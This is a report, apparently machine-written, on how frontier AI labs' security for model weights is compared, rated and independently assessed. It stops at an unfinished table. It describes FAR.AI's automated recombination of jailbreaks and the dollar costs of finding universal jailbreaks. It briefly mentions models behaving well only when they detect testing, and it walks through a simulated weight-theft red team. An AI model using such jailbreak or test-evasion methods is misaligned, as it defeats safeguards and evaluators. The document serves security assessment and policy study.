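In its plan for models that could automate research, Anthropic says it "broadly" expects "to lead the industry" in practices that reduce the risks from AI, and that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Its forecast about its rank covers alignment and monitoring as well as security, so Anthropic could lead overall while trailing a rival on protecting model weights.

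Checking the forecast would require comparable measurements at several labs. Anthropic may not have them either, since it concedes in its policy that it will often lack the information to judge what competitors have done. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and justifies carrying on partly because its own models add relatively little, it must describe in its Risk Report how its safeguards compare with competitors'. That could make some of its evidence public, though readers would still be relying on one company's view of its rivals.

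Other companies make different kinds of claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes the published policies of 12 companies, including xAI, Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

| Company and claim | What it is about | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects "to lead the industry" | Rank, across all its work on reducing risk | The same tests at Anthropic and its main rivals, with a separate result for security |
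| xAI has "appropriate information security standards" | Adequacy, by a measure xAI doesn't name | The names of the standards and the systems they cover, then an inspection |
| Amazon uses named encryption methods and certified key storage | Particular measures | An inspection showing that every copy of the weights has this protection |
| G42 says its security should make theft "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups | Protection against named attackers | Long, realistic attacks by a team with similar skills and resources |

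Amazon's claim is the easiest to check, but good encryption doesn't stop a bribed employee who is allowed to decrypt the file. G42 describes what a customer or government would most like to know, but it would also be the hardest to prove, because few testers can imitate a state's hackers and passing one test doesn't rule out a different attack.

### Scoring the published promises

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, scored each company's safety framework on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. A company got 0% on a criterion its framework never mentioned, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for the highest possible standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more reviewed the scores for consistency. The team published a reason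 for each of the 780 scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores for security measures, which the study calls "containment", varied much more, from 0% to 74%. Amazon came first because its framework describes its security infrastructure in nearly three pages. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%, and both had described their current or next set of measures in some detail, but not those for more dangerous models.

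A separate criterion was whether a company says how secure it needs to be at each level of model capability. G42 scored 90%, and Google DeepMind scored 75% for tying its levels to RAND's. OpenAI scored 10% because it didn't state how much security would be enough. The company that best described its security measures was therefore different from the one that most clearly explained which attackers those measures should stop.

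Two results bear on whether labs will keep up with attackers. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes in outside risk, such as attackers becoming more capable. They tracked their models' capabilities but hardly mentioned those of thieves. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to confirm that their security was sufficient, and each scored 25% for it.

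Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any peer had written on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" is only 54% overall, but it is three times the median score, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of behaviour. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. Because the panel used absolute standards, a company could rank first without getting an A, as Anthropic did with a C+.

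| Company | Security measures (Stelling and colleagues) | Whole framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 18% | Not included |
| Microsoft | 49% | 18% | Not included |
| Anthropic | 40% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 40% | 33% | C |
| Meta | 10% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | 16% | F |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | Not included |

Anthropic is the best of these companies in two columns and behind two others in the remaining one. "Best in class" therefore depends on the measure and on which companies are compared. The index leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver, while Stelling and colleagues leave out DeepSeek and Mistral, which had published no framework.

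Neither study shows which company's weights are safest. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess practices such as spending on cybersecurity to protect weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It instead looks at how companies assess the cyber risks from their models, which mainly concerns misuse, so the C+ is not a security grade. Its survey didn't fill the gap, because only five of the nine companies answered and none of the survey's four parts is devoted to protecting weights.

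### What published documents leave out

Relying on documents is a bigger problem for security than for most other subjects. A lab can publish its whistleblowing rules in full without weakening them, but it has good reasons not to publish its network layout. A lab that kept excellent defences secret would therefore score below one that described mediocre defences in detail. xAI's 0% shows that its framework contains almost nothing about its security measures, but it may still have some.

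Companies may also fail to keep their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. The method gives credit for a promise regardless of how well the company carries it out, so a lab that commits to an outside audit gets credit even if it later picks an auditor who knows little about state hackers.

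The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Since then, both Anthropic and OpenAI have substantially changed their actual defences, and the scores don't reflect those changes.

The two studies are not fully independent. The institute's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the institute's own panel does the grading. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning, so readers can check for favouritism.

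Even so, the two studies disagree in places. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. They explain that they count explicit commitments, and that Google often uses its framework to describe only what it "may" do. The index also counts research and test results. Both rankings can be accurate for what they measure, so a lab can often find one that makes it look good.

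Comparing the defences themselves requires somebody to look inside the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessments of leading labs' safety and security practices. These assessments could rely on more than published documents.

### What labs tell one another

Labs can learn things from each other that they would never publish. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement as the first of its kind.

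The part about threats matters most for lab security. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to manipulate frontier models or gain unauthorised access to them. Members may share information about likely attackers, their methods and technical indicators, such as the address of a server that an intruder used. If one lab finds such an address in its records, the other five can search theirs the same day. A warning about a breach at a supplier, like the one at Mercor, could be just as useful, since labs may use the same suppliers.

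According to the update, members have shared all three kinds of information, and this has helped them improve their models' safety and security. The update doesn't give the number of warnings shared or describe an attack that a warning stopped. Most of its concrete examples concern jailbreaks and dangerous prompts. The agreement may have greatly improved the labs' own security, but there is little public evidence of this.

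Sharing is also voluntary. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are not members, though the Forum plans a trial with other frontier companies. Members also have legal reasons to be careful, since antitrust law is a concern when competitors share information and export controls can restrict sending technical details abroad. Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that companies need clearer guidance on what these laws let them share. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer protections to encourage sharing, and noted that threat intelligence is more mature in cybersecurity than in AI.

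Forum members can pool warnings without revealing how well each is protected, and what they share is confidential. A member could learn from the others that its defences are behind and fix them without anyone outside finding out. That is good for security, but the Forum isn't designed to rank its members and gives customers no way to check a claim to be best in class.

### Comparing labs with other industries

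A lab can also compare itself with organisations that have been defending valuable secrets for longer. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework gives both a common vocabulary. Its current version, from 2024, lists desirable outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation describes the outcomes it achieves now in a "current profile" and those it wants to achieve in a "target profile", then works to close the gap between them. Four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", describe how thoroughly an organisation manages risk.

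The framework is useful for finding things an organisation has overlooked. A lab that has spent heavily on keeping intruders out may discover that it has no plan for recovering from a break-in. But each organisation chooses its own targets, and the framework doesn't specify which attackers a lab should be able to stop. Two labs could both meet their targets even if one had aimed much lower.

NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 Task Force used for its draft standard, is more specific because it lists individual controls, so an assessor can check whether a lab has each one. The assessor still has to judge whether the chosen controls are strong enough and whether they cover the systems that hold the weights. The same questions apply to any security certificate a lab holds.

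Labs seem to be behind other industries on governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had internal auditors and senior risk officers who can challenge the people running the business. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 AI companies scored 0% on internal audit and eight scored 0% on having an executive in charge of risk. Because these practices are well established elsewhere, the researchers suspect that AI companies simply haven't adopted them.

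Matching a bank's defences may still not be enough, because a lab can't recall stolen weights the way a bank can often cancel a stolen card or refund a customer. Cloud companies and defence contractors face more of the attackers that labs face, but they have also been breached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that intruders got into Microsoft's email systems, and defence contractors lost the F-35 plans to Chinese hackers. An AI lab could be as careful as either industry and still have its model stolen.

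### A minimum built from what peers already do

The non-profit FAR.AI has tried to turn peer comparison into a minimum standard. Its test covers misuse filters, not whether someone could steal a lab's weights, but a similar method might work for lab security.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into basic parts and built a tool that automatically recombined them. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. It then estimated how much an attacker using the tool would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

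For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field, and $24 was enough to find one that worked for hacking alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The accompanying Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI included only attacks that at least one developer's defences already stop. A company that fails the standard therefore can't say that the necessary defence is impossible or would ruin its product, because a competitor already sells a product that has it.

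FAR.AI stresses that its standard is a floor and that passing it doesn't certify a model as secure. It tested a selection of known attacks, and its main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as that attacker. Also, if no company has a defence against some attack, a standard built from existing defences can't require one.

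A similar floor for lab security could start with measures that labs have announced, such as Anthropic's two-person approval for access to weights and OpenAI's offline training of frontier models. Any lab without these protections would have to explain why it can't do what a direct competitor does. But an OC4 operation might still breach a lab that adopted all of them, and the floor would omit the tamper-proof hardware that SL5 needs, since no lab is known to have it.

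Checking would also be harder than it was for FAR.AI, which could test the four models by sending them prompts. An outside tester can't find out whether a lab requires two approvals before someone copies a file, so labs would have to let assessors in. Otherwise, the floor would be another list of published promises that outsiders couldn't verify.

### When a whole industry lags behind

American courts dealt with a similar question in a case about two tugboats. In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three coal barges. On 8 March, government radio broadcasts predicted strengthening easterly winds. Four other tugs with similar tows took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their captains' own radio sets, which didn't work properly, so they missed the broadcasts and kept going. A gale hit them the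 next day, and each lost a barge.

The owners of the barges and the coal argued that the tugs should have carried working radios, although no statute required it. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), agreed in *The T.J. Hooper*, relying largely on custom. One captain had testified that 90% of the tugs on that coast had radios, and Coxe found that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice".

On appeal, Hand (1932) upheld the decision in *The T.J. Hooper* but disagreed that tug owners had a general custom of supplying radio sets. Only one company supplied them to its tugs, and many of the sets belonged to the captains. He held the owner of the two tugs liable anyway. He wrote that reasonable care is in most cases the care that people commonly take, but that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and "never may set its own tests, however persuasive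 be its usages".

This famous passage went further than the case required. Some tugs did have radios, so Hand could simply say that their owners or captains were right and the others "too slack". He didn't have to decide what would happen if nobody had bought one. The case also concerned lost cargo under maritime law, and it doesn't set a security standard for AI labs. Still, the passage is a good answer to a lab that defends a weakness by pointing out that its competitors share it. The EU's Code of Practice similarly defines the "state of the art" as going beyond accepted best practice.

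The limits of Hand's argument also make sense for labs. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and already on sale, and it gave a tug warnings it couldn't get any other way. Blocking unnecessary outbound traffic and screening people again after they are hired are comparable measures for an AI lab. A chip that nobody has designed yet isn't an "available device". Under this reasoning, a lab couldn't use the lack of SL5 hardware as an excuse for skipping the affordable measures.

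The two judges had much the same evidence about radios but disagreed because Coxe counted the sets on board, while Hand counted the owners who supplied them. Anyone describing industry practice at AI labs faces the same choice. If most researchers avoid keeping weights on their laptops but only one lab forbids it, the practice would look common in a survey of staff but not in a survey of company rules.

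Hand also used peer comparison against the tugs. He treated the four captains who took shelter as impartial experts whose conduct showed what a careful sailor would do. Their caution counted against the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, while the other owners' failure to supply radios was no excuse. Peer comparison works best for AI labs when it is used the same way. A protection at one lab is good evidence that others could have it, but if no lab has it, they may all be careless.

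### What peer comparison is good for

Comparing labs with their peers takes far less work than testing them against a state-level attacker. Stelling and colleagues needed a small team and a little over 100 pages of company documents, while imitating an OC4 operation properly could take 100 people working for a year. Comparison also settles arguments about feasibility and shows a company exactly which clause or measure to copy.

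Publicity may encourage companies to copy their peers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the last two editions of the *AI Safety Index*, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It is hard to say how much the index contributed to these changes without knowing what each company would have done anyway.

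Ranking may give the top company the least reason to improve. Lab C in the earlier example is already first at SL3, so paying for SL4 would not improve its rank. Its cheapest way to stay first is to stop improving until A or B catches up, even though attackers won't wait for that to happen.

Standards that depend on competitors can also fall. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. If one company lowers its standards, the others can then measure themselves against a lower baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, like Anthropic, worries that fixed requirements could put a careful company at a disadvantage. That is a fair reason to want the same rules for every company, but it doesn't make any lab more secure.

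A lab could avoid most of these problems by stating both its rank and its level of protection. Suppose an outside firm assessed the systems holding four labs' most capable models in November 2026, using the same version of RAND's benchmarks. The leading lab might announce that it was the only one of the four to reach SL3 and that none had reached SL4. Its customers would learn that it was ahead of the other three and that a capable state could probably still steal its model.

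## What do outside assessments show today?

No outsider is publicly known to have inspected how several frontier labs protect their best models and then published a rating for each. Labs do hold the same security certificates as other software companies and pay outsiders to hunt for flaws. In December 2026 the press reported ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale, but Anthropic says the assessors had no access to its internal systems.

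### What the usual checks cover

| Check | What outsiders examine | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the company's chosen controls are well designed, on one date | Whether staff follow them |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether those controls also worked over several months | Attacks that go around the controls |
| ISO 27001 | How the company manages its security risks | Whether the risks it accepts are small enough |
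| Penetration test | Whether a team can break into a defined target in a set time | Other targets and longer attacks |
| Bug bounty | Whatever volunteers choose to test, within the rules | Flaws that nobody found, or that somebody sold elsewhere |

SOC 2 is an audit report designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes one of its systems and the controls that protect it, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add other subjects such as privacy.

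Suppose a lab requires two people to approve any access to its model weights. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the rule and checks on, say, 30 June that the system is set up to enforce it. For a Type II report, the auditor might also pick 25 of the 400 approvals from the past six months and check each for a second name. If eight of the 400 lacked one, there would be a 59% chance that the sample included none of them. A 2% error rate may be tolerable in an expenses system, but it is more serious here because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. Someone who bypassed the approval system would also leave no approval for the auditor to sample.

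A Type II report lists the failures the auditor found, so two companies can both have one with quite different results. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read one.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to identify its risks, decide what to do about each and keep improving. An accredited body audits it, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years and returns for shorter checks each year. The requirement to keep improving suits a lab whose attackers are improving too. But the company decides how much risk it will accept, so it could decide that theft by a foreign government is too expensive to prevent and still get its certificate.

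By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both listed a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification on their trust pages, where companies publish security information for customers. Google listed both for its cloud business, which sells access to its Gemini models. Each document covers only the systems named in its scope, and OpenAI's listing was for its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. These documents are useful to a company deciding whether to upload its contracts, but they are much weaker evidence about the security of the model weights, since a training cluster or a research copy of the model may lie outside the scope. Neither standard measures a lab against RAND's classes of attacker.

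### Paying people to break in

Penetration testers attack the lab, but usually for a short time. Three testers working for two weeks put in 30 person-days. RAND's OC3 category, which includes criminal syndicates, covers operations by ten professionals over several months, and four months of their work comes to more than 800 person-days. Testers can make up some of the difference if the lab gives them its code and employee logins, as RAND's SL3 benchmark requires. If testers without that access find no weaknesses, the lab has learned little about whether it could stop such a group.

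The choice of scenario matters as much as the time spent testing. In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic said it would have a range of outside red teams and penetration testers simulate insider threats and attacks through its software suppliers. It also planned to test its physical security. These are the right scenarios to test, since attackers have got into labs through suppliers more than once. But the plans were non-binding, and outsiders can't learn from them what the testers found.

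A bug bounty stays open all year, so it can catch flaws that appear after the testers have left. OpenAI's bounty produced unusually good public evidence in July 2026, when Hacktron used it to report its own intrusion. But an absence of reports is hard to interpret, because a less scrupulous finder may sell a flaw to somebody else. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500, while brokers have offered up to $2.5 million for the most valuable zero-days. Bounty rules also normally forbid bribing staff or entering buildings, which leaves insiders and physical security untested.

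Some bug bounties test only for jailbreaks, so a lab could run an excellent one without anyone testing how it protects its stored weights from theft. In its current policy, Anthropic lists bug bounties among its ways of "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks", and it wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the bounty participants.

### The ratings of December 2026

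On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, says the two sources knew the assessment results. The rating suggests that both labs can deal with conventional attacks but remain exposed to advanced espionage by states.

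News outlets reported the rating slightly differently. Mehta's summary puts both companies below level 3, while the text of the same article puts them "at or below" it. The difference matters because a lab that misses an essential part of SL3 rates only SL2 under RAND's scheme. "Just below level 3" could therefore describe a lab that lacks one control or one that has barely begun to defend against insiders.

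It is also unclear who did the rating. Reuters names RAND only as the author of the scale. The claim that RAND did the assessments comes from Anthropic. Faisal reports that Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and said RAND had conducted them without access to the company's internal systems. Neither Reuters nor Faisal quotes RAND or gives the date of the assessments, the systems they covered or the version of the benchmarks used.

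Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House National Security Council and has researched both labs' security, supported the rating under her own name. She told the Financial Times that the two labs were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to stop a highly capable state such as China. "We have been warning about this for years," she added. Her statement carries more weight than an anonymous one because readers can judge her experience. But it may not be independent confirmation, since she could have been relying on the same assessments.

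According to Mehta, Rosen thinks the labs need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These steps could slow the development of new models. She also wants the US government to give the labs classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger's call for governments to require more of the labs is a judgement about policy and doesn't show which level they have reached.

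The gap between level 3 and a state's abilities looked especially relevant that week. On the same Friday, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to get into networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters couldn't verify that report either, and China has denied such accusations in the past. Faisal points out that an adversary who stole the labs' recent discoveries about encryption might be able to read large amounts of sensitive Western data. The NSA says adversaries are already storing some of that data in the hope of decrypting it later. In a joint statement, the NSA and other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread.

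### What an assessor can judge from outside

The lack of inside access matters much less for some conclusions than for others. Even without it, outsiders have reason to doubt that Anthropic has reached SL4, the level meant for state hackers, because Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop the strongest state hackers. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness. The statement also covers OpenAI, but in that case it is a competitor's opinion.

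It is far harder to tell whether either lab is at SL3 or just under it. An outsider can sometimes show that a lab falls short, because one serious gap is enough. A published policy, an exposed server or a former employee might reveal it. To show that a lab meets SL3, an assessor would have to confirm protections that aren't visible from outside, such as limits on how many people can copy the weights.

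Here is an example with invented numbers. SL3 depends on 40 measures, and an outsider confirms 15 of them. If each of the other 25 independently has a 97% chance of being in place, the chance that all 25 are in place is 47%. In practice, a lab that is careful about one measure is likely to be careful about others, so the true chance would be higher, but the outsider couldn't say by how much.

Anthropic is probably most likely to fall short on insiders, since SL3 covers them and ASL-3 leaves out the sophisticated ones. An assessor could have marked the company down for this from documents alone. That might be too harsh, because Anthropic may protect itself better than its standard requires. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times in November that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring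 for insider risk.

Constantin also reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It has also put Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security. Both labs evidently take the threat of spies seriously, but much of this information comes from the companies themselves or from people familiar with their plans. It also describes the labs' efforts without showing how well the model weights are protected, including how many researchers can read them.

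Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made before its stock market listing in November, is somewhat better evidence, because a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in such a document. Anthropic wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. The filing is good evidence of the threat, but it doesn't show how many false applicants, if any, were hired.

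An outside rating can be too low because labs keep some of their best defences secret. It can also be too high because labs have lapses they don't know about, like the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. An assessor who relied on written policies would give a lab credit for a security control that had stopped working.

Anthropic's objection to the method is reasonable, but in Faisal's account the company did not offer a different level. Only Anthropic can grant the access that it says RAND lacked. The Jerusalem Post reports that on the day the ratings came out, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems to assess models' capabilities and safety measures. If Anthropic gave similar access to people who know how to attack a network, they could check the rating directly.

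### Earlier estimates

The December ratings are close to what other outsiders had already guessed.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most frontier labs finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 | Her own impression |
| Around mid-2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Frontier labs broadly at SL3 | No method given |
| December 2026 | Assessors not named by Reuters | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | No inside access, according to Anthropic |

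In *Security*, Thiergart estimated that some very advanced labs might be starting on parts of SL4 and that others were still much lower. She made it clear that this was her own estimate and said that the labs' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, she was better placed to know than most. She was also arguing publicly for stronger security, so she had some reason to emphasise how far the labs had to go.

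Concern about uneven security across labs predates these ratings. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI risks, had criticised lab security. The company's Edouard Harris considered security "far lower" at smaller labs than at large companies such as Google and Microsoft. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. Harris's remark can't be converted into a RAND level, but it is a reason not to assume that "frontier labs are at SL3" is true of every frontier lab.

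The estimates agree with one another, though perhaps partly because they come from a fairly small group of specialists who talk to the same people. Security may still have improved between May 2025 and December 2026, since each level is wide and a lab could close dozens of gaps without reaching the next one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that Anthropic already allowed only approved programs to run, which is one of the measures on the SL4 list. Anthropic also limited how much data could leave its network, but it enforced the limit through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware. A lab can have advanced measures like these and still miss SL3 because of a weakness somewhere else.

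The ratings could also be out of date. If the assessors relied on documents from the spring, they would have missed most of what Anthropic's security push achieved. But if attackers improved faster than the labs did, a lab could have worked hard for 18 months without becoming safer.

### Review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy sets a minimum for outside review of its Risk Reports. The company must arrange a full external review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A report that meets only one of these conditions doesn't require a review.

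Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company focused on its public mission, has also had the power to request a review, which may be public or private, and to approve the reviewers. These changes make it harder for managers to avoid scrutiny or pick a friendly reviewer, but they depend on the trust knowing enough about security to tell when a review is needed.

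The independence rules bar a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Individual reviewers can't have one either, or be close to anyone who works there. The organisation shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers can't disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

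Their required expertise is less suited to assessing lab security. Anthropic's policy says reviewers need significant experience of evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies in models, and should know how such evaluations can mislead. For example, a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Someone who is excellent at spotting this may be unable to judge whether a data centre's network could withstand ten professional hackers. Anthropic may split a report between specialists, and could give the security chapter to a security expert, but the policy doesn't require this.

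The reviewers also work mainly from a document. Anthropic sends them the Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions, so they see considerably more than the public does. It expects to answer some follow-up questions and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did. The policy doesn't entitle them to log in to Anthropic's systems, interview the staff who guard the weights or try to steal a file. If the report mistakenly describes a control as working, they may have no way to find out.

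About once a year, Anthropic pays a third party for a separate review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review is meant to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared within six months of the last one and that the required people approved it, but a theft of the model weights during that time might not affect the result.

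Anthropic acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for such outside reviews and calls its approach an experiment. It also says it wants to work towards comprehensive public reviews of its Risk Reports, which would go beyond what it is required to do.

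## What would a full independent assessment involve?

In a full assessment, outsiders would inspect a lab's systems, question its staff and try to steal its model. UK regulators have run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Banks and other financial firms hire professional attackers to break into their live systems. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* describes the procedure, much of which would suit an AI lab.

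### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a lab with 1,500 employees claims to protect its best model to SL3 on RAND's scale, and hires an outside firm to check the claim. The lab, its figures and its faults are invented.

The lab and the assessors agree that the assessment will cover every system that holds a copy of the model, including those that hold research copies or versions made for one customer. The lab first wanted the assessors to examine only the service its customers use, but they insisted on the wider scope.

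The two sides then agree on which attackers to simulate. For SL3, these are OC3 attackers, whether an outside team or an insider. The mock attackers will try to copy the weights, alter them unnoticed and read the most valuable research code. Only copying the weights affects the SL3 rating, so the assessors will report on the other two goals separately. Under CBEST, the regulator chooses which of a bank's services to test, the bank proposes the systems behind them, and the two agree on the attackers' goals.

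The assessors now make their own inventory of what the lab has to protect. The lab's register lists 14 copies of the weights. Storage records, backups and cloud bills show 17, including a forgotten backup and a copy left with a cloud company after a trial. The assessors also ask the lab to account for its computing time, since unexplained hours could mean poor records or an unlisted model.

Suppliers with access to the weights have to agree to the tests. One refuses, so the assessors will state in their report that they could not test it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that assessors count it against the lab if the lab itself refuses access without a good reason.

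Assessors check that a control exists and then that it works. For example, a lab's rules might require two people to approve any copying of the weights. The assessors first confirm that the software contains this rule. Then they try to make a copy with one approval, and the system blocks them. They also compare a year of approvals with the storage system's own log, which shows 412 copies but only 409 with approvals. The other three came from an emergency account that engineers use when the approval system is down, so checking a sample of the approvals would have missed them.

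Interviews show how people work when the rules are inconvenient. Two researchers mention that the protected server is slow, so their team debugs on an ordinary machine that can read the weights. The assessors hold these interviews without managers present because employees may not speak freely in front of them. Brundage and colleagues report that at Boeing, 39% of the employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

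The red team comes next, and CBEST divides this work between two companies. One spends about 10 weeks studying who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it, and the other spends about 14 weeks carrying out the attacks. Only a small control group at the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to real intruders. The group can stop the test if it risks causing damage.

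At the lab, the red team runs one campaign through a supplier and another with a researcher's login, to simulate a bribed employee. The target is a file of random numbers with the same size and protection as the weights, so no real weights leave the building. In the first campaign, the lab's staff notice the intruders on the ninth day and shut them out. In the second, the red team copies the file from the ordinary machine the researchers mentioned and sends it out in small pieces over five weeks without anyone noticing.

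The assessors grade each finding by what it would allow an OC3 attacker to do:

| Finding | How the assessors found it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers read the weights on an ordinary machine | Interviews, then the red team | Rules out SL3 |
| An emergency account avoids the second approval | Comparing copies with approvals | Rules out SL3 |
| Three copies of the weights are missing from the register | Storage, backup and billing records | Rules out SL3 |
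| One critical update took nine days instead of seven | Update records | Fix within a month |
| The lab has 70 security staff, and the benchmark is 75 | Staff records | Accepted, with a written reason |

The lab may correct factual errors in the draft, and the assessors record its objections. The lab then has three months to fix problems before anything becomes public.

Removing the ordinary machine wouldn't be enough, because the researchers would still have a slow server and might find another way around it. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which reviews a year of tests, recommends fixing such underlying causes and checking that each repair works in practice. The lab buys a faster protected server. The red team repeats its insider campaign and fails, and the assessors confirm the other repairs. They publish a summary with the original SL2 rating, the new SL3 rating, the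 dates, the scope and the supplier they could not test.

The summary also has to state when the rating will lapse. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. This lab's rating lasts 12 months at most, and the assessors return sooner in any of these cases:

- The lab trains a model capable enough to attract stronger attackers.
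- It opens a data centre or gives a new supplier access to the weights.
- Somebody breaches the lab or one of those suppliers.
- The lab replaces an important control, such as the approval system.

Assessors may only need to visit the site when a lab adds a new data centre, but a breach could require another red-team exercise. Incidents can also lead to new tests in finance, where the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* lists them as a reason for testing, alongside requests from a regulator or the firm itself.

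The length of an assessment is a bigger problem for labs than for banks. A CBEST test takes 9 to 12 months on average. Major AI models come out about every 110 days, according to an estimate cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Two or three could therefore appear during one assessment. The assessors should test the systems that hold whichever model is currently best, so that the results don't become obsolete with each release.

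### What a failed attack proves

Suppose that ten independent red-team campaigns all fail to steal the weights. If each had a 26% chance of success, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 5%. The results therefore can't rule out a true success rate of up to 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after n failures the highest success rate p still compatible with the results is:

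p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Campaigns, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate not ruled out | Time needed, at 14 weeks each, one after another |
|---|---|---|
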